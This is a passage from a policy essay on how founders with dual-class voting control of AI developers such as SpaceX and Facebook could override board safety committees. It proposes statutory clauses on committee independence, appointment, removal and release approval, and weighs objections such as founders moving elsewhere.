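Mandatory disclosure is the mildest protection. A law could require the company to publish its reasons whenever a committee member leaves, even at the end of a term, and let the member publish a reply. British company law gives directors facing removal a similar right to have a written statement sent to shareholders and to speak at the meeting. Disclosure leaves the founder's votes intact but makes dismissing a member riskier for the founder, especially if customers or regulators are watching.

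### Ending the extra votes

A sunset on unequal voting rights removes the source of the controller's power over appointments and removals. The Council of Institutional Investors wants companies that list with unequal votes to move to one vote per share within seven years, unless each class of shares votes separately for an extension. Cremers and colleagues found that dual-class companies began to trade at a discount in the seventh year after their IPO, which gives some support for that timing.

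If Facebook had adopted this standard when it went public in May 2012, Zuckerberg's extra votes would have ended in May 2019, two months before the privacy settlement. His share of the votes would now roughly match his 13.5% of the equity, and the other shareholders could realistically elect a different board.

A sunset would do less at SpaceX. Musk had about 46% of the equity after the offering, counting all his unearned shares. If a sunset gave every share one vote, SpaceX would no longer be a controlled company, but he would still win an ordinary election at 90% turnout. The company listed in June 2026, so a seven-year sunset wouldn't take effect until 2033. That may be soon enough to protect investors from an aging founder, but a committee deciding whether next month's AI model is safe would need independence much sooner.

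The UK has a narrower sunset. Under the FCA's *UKLR 5.4 Constitutional arrangements*, most investors that are not individuals lose their extra votes ten years after listing. Founders who hold shares personally can keep their extra votes without a time limit, but can transfer them only to an entity that they wholly own or that was set up for their sole benefit. This seems to stop heirs from inheriting control.

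A sunset could also make a safety committee less secure. A law that ended every special class of shares after seven years would end the Anthropic trust's power to elect directors along with the founders' extra votes. Lawmakers would have to decide which kinds of control they wanted to end.

### What happens if a law copies the audit committee's test

Six AI companies have already promised board oversight of safety. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the voluntary accord of September 29 calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee would receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixed any problems. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg said that boards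 would independently review the auditors' reports.

Mascellino describes no test for the committee's independence, no rule about who appoints or removes its members, and no power for the committee to stop a release. Musk and Zuckerberg signed the accord, and each could apparently comply while keeping the power to replace the committee's members. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

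California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish how they manage serious risks, but neither appears to set rules for who must sit on a board committee or what would make its members independent.

Suppose Congress went further and required a safety committee whose members all met the independence test in Rule 10A-3. SpaceX could comply immediately by giving the job to its audit committee, whose three members all have long ties to Musk.

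Suppose the three still voted to delay a model. Musk could replace them with three directors who passed the same test, and SpaceX could release the model a few weeks later. Its safety committee would have met the law's definition of independent throughout. If the committee could only advise, Musk could overrule it without replacing anyone.

The test also screens for the wrong ties, those that might make someone tolerate false accounts. An investor with $1 billion of the developer's shares can pass, even though they would gain $10 million if an early release raised the share price by 1%.

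### Clauses that would close the gap

A stronger law might contain provisions like these:

1. **Coverage.** The law applies to any company that develops AI systems above a set level of capability, whether or not its shares are listed, and to any parent that controls the company.
2. **Independence.** For the past five years, a member must have had no job, fee, investment or close personal tie with the company, its controller or the controller's other businesses. Members own no shares in the developer and can't work for the controller for three years after leaving.
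3. **Appointment.** A panel outside the company, with expertise in AI and security, fills the committee's three board seats. The company can object only that a candidate breaks the independence rule or is a security risk.
4. **Removal.** Each member serves one six-year term. The company can end it early only for serious misconduct, incapacity or loss of independence, and only if a court agrees. Delaying a release is never a ground for removal.
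5. **Notice.** The company tells the regulator before it tries to remove a member or change the committee's size, powers or budget, and no such change takes effect for 60 days. The regulator can block changes that would weaken the committee. Members who leave for any reason send the regulator a statement.
6. **Release.** The company gives the committee its test results at least 21 days before a release and can't proceed without approval. The committee can delay a release for up to 90 days if it gives written reasons, and the regulator must approve anything longer. The company can appeal at any time.
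7. **Duty.** When judging a release, members put preventing serious harm to the public ahead of profit, and shareholders can't sue them for doing so honestly.

The appointment clause is the hardest to get right. Letting the founder's board pick each member from three people proposed by the panel would be a compromise, but it could make a compliant member much more likely. Suppose a third of qualified candidates would never resist the founder, and the founder can tell which ones. The chance that at least one of three randomly chosen candidates is compliant is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, compared with 33% if the panel chose a single candidate at random.

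The notice clause is needed because a founder can defeat a committee in many ways without removing anyone. The board could add six friendly members, halve the budget or create a second committee with overlapping powers. The release clause also needs an evaluator whom management can't dismiss, as in the FTC order, because the committee can only judge tests that someone has run.

Congress would probably have to pass such a law, because the appeals court's 1990 decision on shareholder votes suggests that the SEC couldn't impose most of these terms under its existing powers.

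### Why public shareholders may be the wrong people to ask

The Israeli, Italian and UK rules make some directors accountable to public shareholders. This works much better for a dispute over the founder's pay, where public shareholders bear most of the cost, than for a safety decision. In the earlier example, public shareholders shared in the developer's $500 million gain from a release that caused $3 billion of harm.

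Large index funds might see it differently, because they also own shares in the companies that a dangerous AI system could harm. Suppose a fund owns the same percentage of the developer and of every other listed company. Outsiders bear $2.5 billion of the harm in the example, so the fund loses overall if more than a fifth of this falls on other listed companies. A cyberattack on banks and utilities might well meet that condition. But harm to people who own no shares wouldn't count towards that fifth, and fund managers rarely base their votes on such calculations.

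Pacces, in *Controlling the corporate controllers’ misbehaviour*, recommends that other shareholders select only a minority of the directors, and that those directors deal only with conflicted transactions, because restraints on a controller also limit the freedom to run the company. If Pacces is right, there is even less reason to rely on investors' directors to protect safety. An outside panel avoids this problem, but it replaces shareholders' interests with the judgment of whoever appoints it.

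### A protected committee that gets it wrong

The clauses would give three committee members the power to delay a product worth billions, and would make those members very hard to dismiss. The members might be too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster but probably never hear about a useful model that arrived three months late. Some delays would also be dangerous, for example if the model could help hospitals repair security flaws.

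An example with invented numbers shows roughly how accurate the committee would have to be. Suppose a developer plans 100 releases, five of which would each do $2 billion more harm than good. The committee stops four of the five, preventing $8 billion in net harm, but wrongly delays ten safe models. The committee does more good than harm as long as the average mistaken delay costs less than $800 million. If only one release in 100 were dangerous and the committee stopped it, the limit would fall to about $200 million.

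A committee like this is therefore easier to justify for a few very capable systems than for every update. The 90-day limit and the right of appeal also keep mistakes from doing too much harm. They make the committee accountable for its reasons without making it depend on the founder's approval.

Another serious objection is that a regulator able to overrule the committee could approve or reject models itself, without a committee. The committee's advantage is that its members would work inside the company, see the test results early and know which employees to question. But the more its powers depend on the regulator, the more it resembles a government licensing system, with the same exposure to politics. According to Mascellino, Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves. A regulator who shared that view could approve every attempt to weaken the committee, so courts would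 need the power to review those decisions too.

### Founders who stay private or move

An exchange rule would not cover any developer that stayed private, as OpenAI has so far. It might also encourage founders to delay an IPO, which would leave the company with fewer disclosure duties and no requirement for an independent audit committee. A law that applied to companies based on their AI systems rather than their stock listings would avoid both problems.

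Changing the state of incorporation is also easy, as SpaceX showed when it moved from Delaware to Texas. A federal law could apply in every state, but a single state would have more trouble applying its rules to companies incorporated elsewhere, because courts normally let the state of incorporation decide how directors take and lose office. It might do better to require the committee's approval as a condition of selling a model to its residents, though companies would probably challenge that too.

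Moving to another country would be harder for a developer that needed American engineers, data centers and customers. A law that covered both development and sales in the United States would reduce the benefit of leaving, but it couldn't stop a founder from using a dangerous model privately abroad.

Competition for listings can still weaken rules like these. When the UK rewrote its listing rules in 2024, it dropped the requirement for a written agreement between a company and its controlling shareholder, according to RPC's *New UK Listing Rules July 2024* (2024). It kept the separate vote on independent directors, which does little more than delay a controller by three months. A safety committee that could stop a founder would give companies a much stronger reason to lobby against the rules or list elsewhere.
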